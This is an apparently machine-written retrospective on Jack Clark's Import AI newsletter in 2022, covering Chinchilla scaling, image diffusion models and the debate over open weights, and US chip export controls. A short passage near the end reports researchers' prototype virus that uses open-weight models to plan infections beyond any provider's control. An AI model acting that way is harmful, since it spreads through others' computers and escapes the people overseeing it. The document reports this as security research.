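# Import AI in 2022: Chinchilla, diffusion models, chip controls and ChatGPT

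## The newsletter in 2022 and what it said about scaling

Jack Clark started Import AI, a newsletter about AI research and policy, in 2016 and wrote about 34 issues in 2022, roughly numbers 279 to 312. That year image generators reached the public, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic, which researches AI safety and trains large language models. Clark reports having worked earlier as policy director at OpenAI and as a technology reporter at Bloomberg and The Register.

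Most of an issue summarizes a handful of papers, products or government announcements. Clark gives each a joking headline, quotes the key passages and adds a comment, usually labelled "Why this matters". The issue closes with a short science-fiction story called Tech Tales and a note on what inspired it. *Import AI 290* (5 April 2022) moved from a Chinese position paper on very large models to a DeepMind paper on training, and ended with a story narrated by an AI that may revisit certain memories only two or three times a year.

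So Clark was reporting on AI while helping to run an AI company. Clark acknowledged this in *Import AI 320* (March 2023), describing working at a company that influences how soon powerful AI arrives, writing a newsletter about the same question, and giving policy advice on what to do about it. Anthropic's business depended on the expectation that bigger training runs give better models, which is relevant context for Clark's enthusiasm about scale.

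"I rarely write about OpenAI releases on Import AI," Clark wrote in a later post that links back to *Import AI 304*, partly because of having worked there. Clark named Whisper, a speech recogniser, as the exception. This deliberate gap in coverage was large in 2022, when OpenAI also released DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT.

### Chinchilla, or how to split a training budget

The DeepMind paper in issue 290 contained the year's most important result on how to train a language model. A language model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is the number of parameters it has. It learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Training requires compute, meaning calculation and the chips that perform it. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide whether a big model trained on relatively little text will be better than a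 smaller one trained on more.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had recommended using most additional compute to train larger models. Its results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

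In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined how to split a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

One was to take models of fixed sizes, train each for several different lengths of time, and record which run had the lowest error at every level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and, within each, train models of many sizes until the budget ran out. Plotted against size, the final error forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley marks the best size for that budget. The remaining method was to fit a formula to all the runs at once:

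$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. DeepMind's fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

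All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be roughly three times larger and train on roughly three times as much text.

To test this, DeepMind trained a model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher. The usual approximation for training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Gopher, that gives 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or about 5.0 × 10²³ operations. For Chinchilla, it gives 5.9 × 10²³, which is close enough for a fair comparison.

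| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average over 62 tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

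In the formula, Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, so the shortage of text added almost five times as much to its loss as the limit on size. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, so its gain came from training on more text. Total loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. The drop is small relative to the total because most of the loss is the fixed E, which no model can remove.

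Something in those constants was off, though. On a fixed compute budget, the best split is where the same small percentage increase in model size or in data would help equally, which is where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the left side is 0.028 and the right side is 0.046, so by DeepMind's own formula the model was still too big. The paper's fit put the ideal size at about 40 billion parameters, while its other two methods supported something near the 70 billion that DeepMind chose.

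Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024). They recovered the data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. DeepMind's constants did not match DeepMind's data, and its error bars were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers traced the fault to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the two sides of the condition for Chinchilla are nearly equal, at 0.0283 and 0.0275. The correction therefore removed an inconsistency and left the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter better supported.

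### What Clark took from it

Clark covered the Chinchilla paper in fewer than 300 words, as the third item of issue 290, and understood its importance. Clark wrote that language models were about to improve without costing more to develop, and that the finding "will change how most developers of large-scale models approach training". Clark also noted that a smaller model is cheaper to adapt and run, which turned out to matter a great deal.

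Clark used the result as a yardstick in later issues. In *Import AI 299* (August 2022), he compared it with an OpenAI method that taught models to fill in missing text without weakening their other abilities. In issue 304, in early October, he noticed that Tsinghua University had trained CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter programming model, on 850 billion tokens, and inferred that its developers had absorbed the DeepMind paper. Their ratio of about 65 tokens per parameter was well above the one the paper recommended. The same issue reported that the startup Mosaic was using the Chinchilla recipe to estimate the cost of training a model of GPT-3's quality. Later that month, Clark (2022) observed in *Import AI 307* that open models such as Meta's OPT and the international BLOOM had not been trained on the optimal amount of data, a fault that the open-source group CarperAI planned to fix in its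 own model.

The newsletter gives the increase in data as "4X" in issue 290, "5X" in issue 299 and "4-5X" in issue 304. These are all roundings of 4.7, which is 1.4 trillion tokens divided by 300 billion. A worse problem is that the shorthand leaves out the reduction in model size. Chinchilla could have 4.7 times the data because DeepMind had cut the model to a quarter of Gopher's size. Keeping all 280 billion parameters and training on 20 tokens for each would require 5.6 trillion tokens, nearly 19 times as much data and compute as Gopher used.

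Either way, developers needed much more text, which is why Clark broke his habit of passing over OpenAI and covered Whisper, its speech recognition model. OpenAI had trained it on almost 700,000 hours of speech from the internet, a third of it in languages other than English. Whisper did not top the standard LibriSpeech test, but OpenAI reported that it made half as many errors as specialised models across a varied set of recordings. In *Import AI 308*, Clark (2022) found some outside support for this. Whisper had the best score on four of the eight speech datasets in a new benchmark from Hugging Face.

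Clark was interested in Whisper as a way to produce training text for language models. People speak far more than they write, much of that speech is on YouTube and TikTok, and a good transcriber can turn it into text. The item's tagline was "we're not going to run out of data to train language models". Clark was right that Whisper would be used this way. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video for GPT-4. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is about 9 billion words, or perhaps 12 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of what Chinchilla was trained on. Transcripts helped, but that amount could not have solved the data problem.

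### Why developers left the ratio behind

In issue 317, in February 2023, Clark wrote that many labs had adopted the Chinchilla idea and made dramatically better models with it. He was right, and by then some developers were already moving away from Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size.

Issue 313, the first of 2023, covered PubMedGPT, a medical model with 2.7 billion parameters that Stanford and Mosaic had trained on a collection of about 50 billion tokens. One pass through the collection would have been about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio. They made six passes, for a total of 300 billion tokens, and said the extra training was worth it. In issue 319, Clark covered Meta's LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters and were trained on more than a trillion tokens, or over 140 tokens per parameter for the smallest.

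These developers were solving a different problem from Chinchilla's, not correcting a mistake in it. "Compute-optimal" refers to the best result for a given amount of *training* compute, and it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Producing or reading a token takes about 2N operations, so once Chinchilla had processed 4.2 trillion tokens for its users, running it would have consumed as much compute as training it. A company that expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model for longer than the ratio recommends, which takes more compute in training but less for every answer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana et al., 2023) formalized this by adding the compute for running the model to DeepMind's formula, and found that the best model gets smaller as expected demand grows.

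The gap has since grown much wider. In November 2024 the developer Simon Willison quoted Clark's remark that Alibaba's Qwen had the largest publicly disclosed token count for a single model so far. Alibaba trained the next generation, Qwen3, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter version, that is more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, over fifty times the Chinchilla ratio. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to train smaller models on more data, because they write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and each token costs less to generate with a smaller model.

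The ratio is also hard to state for many recent models. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for any given token. It was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which is 38 per parameter if all the parameters are counted and about 710 if only those used for each token are. DeepMind fitted its formula to models that use every parameter for every token, so the formula does not determine which count to use.

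Clark's forecast in issue 290 holds up well if read as a forecast about data. Developers did stop treating model size as the main priority. Chinchilla's specific ratio of training tokens to parameters was standard advice for perhaps a year, and is now mostly a reference point for describing how far a model exceeds it.

### Signs of acceleration

Chinchilla fitted Clark's broader argument by the second half of 2022 that capabilities were growing quickly and that existing models could do more than anyone had yet discovered. Clark called these undiscovered abilities a "capability overhang". The evidence for the argument came from very different sources, and some of it was much stronger than the rest.

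In Google's SayCan system, a language model rates how useful each action would be next, the robot's own software rates how feasible each action is from its current position, and the robot does what scores well on both. In *Import AI 300* (August 2022), Clark reported that Google had replaced the system's language model, the 137-billion-parameter FLAN, with the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With PaLM, the robot chose the right sequence of actions 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time, making half as many errors as before. "Bigger is better," Clark concluded, and he thought it significant that PaLM did better even though Google had specially tuned FLAN to follow instructions.

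The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. PaLM also had a broader and better training set, which Google offered as a possible explanation in a sentence that Clark quoted, so the swap can't show whether size or data caused the improvement. Google's next step, which Clark described in issue 313, suggested that data mattered at least as much as size. RT-1, a controller that learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of real robots, raised SayCan's success rate in a test kitchen from 47% to 67%. The broader bet on large pretrained models for robot planning has held up, and robotics groups now routinely build on them.

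Clark covered AlphaTensor more carefully in *Import AI 305* (11 October 2022). DeepMind had turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic operation of neural networks, into a single-player game, and trained an agent to win it in as few multiplications as possible. The agent beat some methods that had stood since the mathematician Volker Strassen's work of 1969, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke of efficiency gains of 10 to 20% across trillions of calculations a day. Clark admitted that he had first taken this for a drop-in speed-up. He then quoted the engineer James Bradbury, who objected that the new methods help with integers and high-precision numbers, but much less with the low-precision numbers that most machine learning uses, where multiplications no longer account for most of the computation. Clark still thought the result mattered, because an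 AI had improved on something people had been refining for 50 years.

Both of them look right. In 2025, DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. The saving came from a better way of dividing ordinary matrix multiplication into pieces for the chip, not from a new Strassen-style method. But an AI had again made AI training more efficient, which was the trend Clark had pointed to.

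Issue 308, of 31 October, had the most dramatic headline, which included the phrase "recursively self-improving LMs (!!!)". Google had PaLM answer each question several times with its reasoning written out, then trained it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 74% to 82%, and the model set new records on four of six reasoning benchmarks. Clark took this as proof of the overhang, meaning that the model already had the ability and researchers only had to draw it out.

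"Recursive" was a stretch. Agreement among a model's own answers is a weak check on whether they are correct, since a model that makes the same mistake most of the time will train itself to make it always. DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, took the idea furthest by using a better check. It learned to reason largely by attempting mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could verify. Clark was right to be excited about the paper two years earlier, though it lacked a reliable way to check the answers.

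A related claim, that some abilities emerge unpredictably with scale, has held up less well. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) shared Jason Wei's list of 137 "emergent abilities", tasks at which small models fail and larger ones suddenly succeed, and called the phenomenon "inherently unpredictable". Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a sum is marked wrong unless every digit is right, the score doesn't show steady improvement until the very end. With partial credit, the curve is often smooth. This weakens the case that something abrupt happens inside the model, though the final ability is just as useful and not much easier to foresee from the pass rate alone.

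In *Import AI 301* (September 2022), Clark reported a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, about 5% of the active field by the organisers' estimate. 72% said the field focused too much on scale, and most rejected the idea that scaling up current systems could solve "practically any important problem". They split 51 to 49 on whether language models could understand language at all. Clark thought the field was dividing into camps and worried that their beliefs would turn into something like religion.

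The same issue covered an essay in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and a co-author argued that a system trained on language alone can only ever reach a shallow understanding. Clark called the question undecided, but suspected that enough text might produce abilities LeCun considered impossible.

The 72% have the worse record on the main disagreement. Their view that the field pays too much attention to scale is partly a judgement about what is worth studying, which no later result can refute. But it was a poor guide to where progress would come from, since large models went on to take over most of the tasks these researchers worked on. The narrower doubt about whether scale alone would be enough has held up better. Between 2022 and 2026, developers did not just enlarge their models. They also trained them on images and sound, used reinforcement learning, gave them software tools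 and had them reason at length before each answer. Most of these additions use a great deal of compute.

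## Image generators and the argument over open release

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and offered it only through its own service. In August the startup Stability AI released a comparable system, Stable Diffusion, as a file that anyone could download. Clark barely covered DALL-E 2 but kept writing about Stable Diffusion for months, mostly because of how Stability had released it.

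### From caption to picture

Both systems are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To train one, developers take a captioned picture, mix in a random amount of noise and have a neural network estimate that noise. They then adjust the network to reduce its average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \rVert^2\right]$$

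Here x_t is the picture at noise level t, y is the caption, ε is the noise the developers added, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, runs the network and subtracts part of the estimated noise. It repeats this, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. The network receives the caption at every step, so the noise gradually turns into a picture that matches the caption.

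DALL-E 2 turns a caption into a picture through an intermediate summary. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how it builds on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model made of two networks. One network turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content and style, and the other does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained the networks to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, using roughly 650 million captioned pictures according to the technical history *Image Generation Models* (2026).

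When a user types a caption, CLIP produces a text embedding. A model known as the prior then generates an image embedding, which is an estimate of what CLIP would produce for a matching picture. The prior makes two of these and keeps the one closer to the text embedding. A diffusion model, the decoder, turns it into a picture of just 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge that to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. With z standing for the image embedding and x for the picture:

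$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

The prior models P(z | y), the probability of an image embedding z given a caption y, and the decoder models P(x | z, y), the probability of an image x given both. Generating the image from an embedding makes variations easy, since running the decoder repeatedly on one embedding gives pictures with the same subject and style but different details.

It improved quality less. Ramesh and colleagues compared a small version of the full system with a small decoder that worked directly from text embeddings. The full system scored 7.99 against the decoder's 9.16 on FID, a measure of how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. People preferred the full system's pictures 57% of the time for realism but only 53% for matching the caption, with a margin of error of 3 points.

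Stable Diffusion's distinctive step is compression, and it has no image embedding. The compression step comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the observation that most of the data in a picture records detail too fine for anyone to notice. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of that data at every step. Training a leading model of that kind could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and generating 50,000 pictures took about five days on a newer processor, or nearly nine seconds each.

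Their solution was to first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture and the other restores it with little visible loss. The diffusion model then removes noise only from the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so the diffusion model has 48 times fewer to process. The text half of CLIP converts the caption into embeddings, and cross-attention lets each region of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. After the last denoising step, the autoencoder restores the full picture in a single pass.

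Rombach and colleagues also tested how much compression worked best. They shrank each side of the picture by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, and trained every version on the same processor for the same number of steps. Models with factors of 1 and 2 learned slowly, and a factor of 32 lost too much detail. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After 2 million steps, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points better than the uncompressed model's. In the paper's April 2022 revision, a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion parameters reached an FID of 12.6. GLIDE, the 6-billion-parameter OpenAI model that DALL-E 2's decoder is based on, had reached 12.2.

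A week after Stable Diffusion's release, Willison (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the finished model was a file of about 4.2 gigabytes and ran on a powerful home graphics card.

### Two sets of terms

OpenAI did not release DALL-E 2's weights, the file that holds the model's parameters. Anyone with that file could run and change the model, so all of OpenAI's safeguards depended on nobody else having it.

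| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Invited testers from April, up to 1,000 more a week from May, beta from July | Academics who applied, then anyone from 22 August |
| Weights | Private | Free to download |
| Forbidden uses include | Violent, adult and political images | Breaking the law, spreading false information, discrimination, medical advice, sexualising children |
| Enforcement | Filters, monitoring and account closures | A licence, plus a filter that users can switch off |
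| Training pictures | Private, with the most explicit removed | Drawn from a public dataset |

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page lists filters on prompts and uploaded pictures, automated and human monitoring, and measures to prevent realistic images of real people's faces. During the closed test, OpenAI also limited how many pictures a user could make at once, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. As a side effect, filtering the training data removed proportionally more pictures of women than of men, and OpenAI had to reweight the remaining data to compensate.

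*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported in May that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. That is at most 1,500 flagged images and about 450 confirmed violations. But the users were mostly people OpenAI had picked because it trusted them, and its filters had already refused many of the worst requests. The figures suggest that the controls worked for that group, but they are poor evidence of what the public would do with an unfiltered model.

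### What Clark wrote about DALL-E 2

Issues 291 to 299, which ran from April to August, have no item on DALL-E 2's launch, in keeping with Clark's habit of passing over OpenAI. He did list DALL-E 2 as an inspiration for the short story in issue 292, in which parents use an image generator to illustrate bedtime stories, and some children come to depend on it and then lose it when their families fall on hard times. In issue 297, he wrote about a Facebook image generator and called such models "cultures in a bottle", because each developer makes its own choices about training data and censorship. He expected the competing versions to become another front in the culture war.

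Clark commented most directly in issue 298, after OpenAI had started charging for DALL-E 2. The artist and game developer David OReilly had called it a scam that let a technology company profit from "a century of human effort". Clark replied that the complaint resembled early objections to sampling in music and to collage. He thought people would react very differently if DALL-E 2 were a free public good, and that many criticisms of AI are really about "technology under capitalism".

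The release of Stable Diffusion as a free download within weeks tested that idea. Artists objected to it just as strongly. Willison, who was thrilled by the model, pointed out that the people who made the training pictures had not consented and that the model threatened their livelihoods. In January 2023 artists sued Stability and two other companies. Stability also sold access to its model, so it wasn't a pure public good, but Clark had underrated the objections about consent and competition, which apply whether or not a model is free.

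In issue 308, at the end of October, Clark covered a study by linguists and AI researchers, including the critic Gary Marcus, that tested DALL-E 2 on eight features of grammar. It mostly drew a dog chasing a man when the prompt was "the man is chasing the dog", and when asked for a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, it gave both of them orange juice. Clark found some of the tests ambiguous, since a picture of someone breaking a vase looks the same whether the prompt is active or passive, but he valued the study as a way to find unknown weaknesses.

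OpenAI already knew about part of the problem seen in the orange juice example. CLIP handles some language badly, such as which property belongs to which object. Ramesh and colleagues had fed the caption to the decoder alongside the image embedding, hoping this would help, but found that it made little difference.

### "Libertarian AI"

LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, came out days before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. It contains 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, paired with their captions. Its makers warned that the links could lead to "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" and advised against using the dataset for finished products. In issue 290, Clark welcomed it because researchers would be able to study how a dataset shapes the models trained on it. Stability used a subset filtered for beauty and had a commercial product within five months.

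When Facebook offered researchers the weights of OPT, its answer to GPT-3, Clark wrote in issue 294 that the release was a direct reaction to companies that sold access to their language models and kept the weights. In issue 300, in August, he described the same pattern in image generators. Google had built Imagen and not released it, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 with filters, and now Stability was offering a model with fewer restrictions. Clark called this "libertarian AI", meaning that attempts to restrict a model encourage other people to build one without the restrictions. He added that markets also just work this way, and that a wide release would produce better evidence about the opportunities and the risks.

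The public release followed, and issue 301 covered it in September. Stability's head, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, said that the model had cost less than $600,000 and that he had paid for it himself. Clark was startled that one motivated rich person could now fund a model that undermined the safety controls on commercial products. He asked about the licence, "how do you bring the hammer down on someone who abuses your model?" Nobody had a good answer, because Stability, unlike OpenAI, could not close a user's account or even see what people were doing with their copies.

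Later that month, in *Import AI 303*, Clark (2022) applied the idea to China, where Baidu's image generator refused to depict Tiananmen Square. He wrote that the Chinese government probably considered this a safety measure, and that Western filters on extremist or conspiracy content worked in much the same way. He thought some constraint was necessary but would always anger people, and he asked how anyone could make models safe if those people responded by building unfiltered ones.

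Clark reported in issue 304, in early October, that Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, had written to the White House about the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion, which people could use to make extremely violent and sexual images. She asked officials to consider every power they had over such models, including export controls. Clark thought there were reasonable safety arguments on both sides. Controlled access limits the harms a developer can foresee, while open release might inoculate people by getting them used to the technology. He feared a culture war between the two camps, with more money flowing into each as the stakes rose.

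Clark had a stake in this argument. In issue 307 he named his own company, Anthropic, among those that kept their most capable language models private. His even-handedness in issue 304 is more credible because he gave real weight to open release, a policy Anthropic did not follow.

In the same issue, Clark noted that Mosaic's estimated cost for a language model of GPT-3's quality, about $450,000, was close to the cost of Stable Diffusion. From this he predicted that many more large language models would soon be released openly, with a burst of activity like the one Stable Diffusion had started in AI art.

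Issue 304 also introduced "reality collapse". Facebook had shown Make-A-Video, which generates short video clips from text, and Clark predicted that people would use such tools to live in custom-made worlds and lose a shared sense of reality. He was right about the technology, since convincing generated video is now common. The social prediction is harder to confirm, partly because most people watch generated video on the same few platforms.

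In issue 307, later in October, Clark reported that Stability had raised $101 million and that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed its model. He described its strategy of spreading the weights and then selling services built on them as "one extreme end of the spectrum". He also joked that $101 million was a lot of capital for a company that was commoditising itself.

Later events bore out the joke. Stability ran short of money, Mostaque resigned in March 2024, and Rombach and other creators of the model left to found Black Forest Labs. That company published the weights of its smaller image generators and offered the best one only through a paid service.

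In December, *Import AI 311* (Clark, 2022) covered Apple's release of software that made Stable Diffusion run much faster on its own chips. Clark suggested that publishing a model's weights could lead huge companies to do free engineering work on it, and pictured someone generating images on a laptop in the back of a cab with no signal. The lack of signal matters most for the argument over release, because no company can monitor a model that runs offline.

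### Restrictions, or cheap compute and open data

Clark's "libertarian AI" theory fits the order of events in 2022, but the work behind Stable Diffusion had started earlier. Rombach and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Their case for wider access was based on the large amount of compute that image generators required, not on OpenAI's filters. They released their own models, but warned that reducing the compute needed would also make deepfakes easier to produce.

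OpenAI also helped Stability by publishing the weights of CLIP in 2021. LAION's volunteers used CLIP to select the captioned pictures Stability needed for training, and the first version of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network to encode prompts.

Still, the dates do not rule out a reaction to something older. OpenAI had announced the original DALL-E in January 2021 and never released it, and open-source groups spent that year trying to reproduce it. Clark's theory does not distinguish between keeping the weights private and filtering what users can make. The early excitement was mainly about access to the weights. Willison's favourite examples from the first week were a Photoshop plugin, a way to turn a crude sketch into a detailed painting, and instructions for running the model on a Mac. Developers could build these because they had the model itself, and none required banned content.

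Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability released in November 2022, was a better test of filtering. Its weights were also open, but Stability had removed adult images from the training data much more strictly. Many users complained and stayed with the old version, and within two weeks Stability released an update with a looser filter. Users also complained about other things, including that the new model was worse at imitating named artists, so the reaction can't be attributed to filtering alone. In 2025, the American company Perplexity did something closer to Clark's example from China when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors and published the result.

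Restrictions create demand for unrestricted models, as Clark said, but they explain less about why Stable Diffusion appeared when it did. Given a cheap method, a free dataset and a backer with $600,000, developers would probably have built an open image generator in 2022 even if OpenAI had imposed no filters.

### After the weights were out

LAION's warning about disturbing content turned out to be an understatement. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024. By October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had also found almost 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark-web forum. Members of the forum recommended openly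 released models that they could run on their own computers.

The discovery of the images in LAION-5B supports both sides. Outsiders found them because the dataset was public, as Clark had hoped when he welcomed it, and they could not have run the same check on OpenAI's private data. But nobody could recall the models already trained on the dataset. Eshoo was right about the specific harm she raised, sexual imagery, and the inoculation argument has little to offer there, since getting used to such pictures does not help the people in them. Her proposed remedy, export controls, was weaker, because it would have come after hundreds of thousands of downloads and would not have stopped people inside the United States. The US government wrote export controls for model weights in January 2025, but it exempted those already published and withdrew the rule four months later.

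Clark's forecast about language models came true quickly. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in early March 2023, and in issue 320 Clark called this a "lab leak" for AI. Within days, programmers were running the smaller versions on a MacBook. Clark wrote that once a model runs on a laptop it is "basically 'game over'" for attempts to control it, and he predicted that an open copy of ChatGPT based on LLaMA would appear within a couple of months. Several appeared in that time. Stability released its first language model, which Mostaque had promised in September 2022, in April 2023, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, according to Superfast AI (2023).

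He was less right about who would train the open models. The $450,000 estimate suggested that startups and rich individuals would do it, as with image models, but the important ones came from large or well-funded companies, first Meta and then Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose total spending was far higher. The supply of open models has therefore depended far more on what suits a small number of firms than on how cheaply outsiders can train them.

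In 2026 the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the strongest closed ones by some months. They are also too large to run on a home graphics card. GLM-5 needs roughly 744 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, about 180 times the size of Stable Diffusion's file. It has to run on a server, so data centre owners gain some of the control that its developer gave up by releasing the weights.

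Smaller models have no such limit, and they have become far more capable. In 2026, Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that academic researchers had built a prototype computer virus around open-weight language models. The virus breaks into computers and uses their graphics processors to run the model that plans its next infections, so no provider can cut off its access by closing an account, as one could with a closed model.

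## The chip controls on China and who has computing power

Governments can do little about a file once people have downloaded it, but they can control the chips that large models need. Few companies can make those chips, and customers buy them in quantities that are hard to hide. Steering AI through access to chips and computing power is called compute governance. The largest attempt at it began in late 2022, when the United States restricted sales to China in two steps. In issue 181, in early 2020, Clark had used the word "chiplomacy" for foreign policy conducted through chips and chip-making tools.

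### The order to Nvidia

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to the company announcement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The order also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both speed and connections to other chips, as Converge Digest reported. Nvidia said up to $400 million in sales was at risk, about 7% of the revenue it expected that quarter. Its competitor AMD disclosed new restrictions at the same time, according to Fortune (2022).

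Clark covered the order in issue 301, on 6 September, and saw three bets behind it. Some US officials believed that AI training chips were too important to sell freely to a rival. They were betting that American chips were meaningfully better than Chinese ones. They may also have expected AI to gain powerful capabilities, which would make it senseless to sell the infrastructure to a country as tensions with it rose.

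Critics thought the order would backfire. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China, so Chinese designers could not win the customers they needed to catch up, and critics argued that the order would give them those customers. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, set out this argument in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He accepted its logic but argued that the rest of the policy would stop Chinese designers from getting competitive chips made.

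### The rule of 7 October

The rest came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which handles export licences for the Commerce Department, replaced letters to individual companies with technical thresholds that applied to everyone. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if it passed two of them:

$$\text{TOPS} \times \text{bits per operation} \geq 4{,}800 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{link speed} \geq 600\ \text{GB/s}$$

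TOPS means trillions of operations per second, and link speed is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding memory. Chips typically work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying TOPS by the number of bits puts operations on numbers of different lengths on one scale. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, gave the speed threshold as 300 TOPS at 16 bits in a public briefing, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022). That is the same limit, since 300 × 16 is 4,800.

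The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its links to other Nvidia chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it reached both thresholds. In November Nvidia began selling the A800 in China. It had the same score, but Nvidia had cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second. The connection to the host computer added another 64, bringing the total to only 464, so the A800 did not need the new licence.

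The A800 still fell into a lower tier of controls, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes as covering chips with at least 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second. Exporters could sell these chips to most Chinese customers, but not to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

Allen explained that the link-speed threshold was meant to exempt chips for single machines, such as games consoles, and restrict those designed for data centres. Developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. Cutting link speed by a third makes each exchange take 50% longer. If exchanges took up a fifth of the training time, the whole run would take 10% longer. That is a mild handicap, given that the controls were meant to keep such chips out of China.

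The rule covered much more than chip sales. Exporters needed a licence for chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer. KPMG quotes the rule as defining a supercomputer as a system with a capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. About 5,000 A800s could reach the 64-bit figure, so chips that were otherwise permitted might need a licence if they were bound for a large enough cluster.

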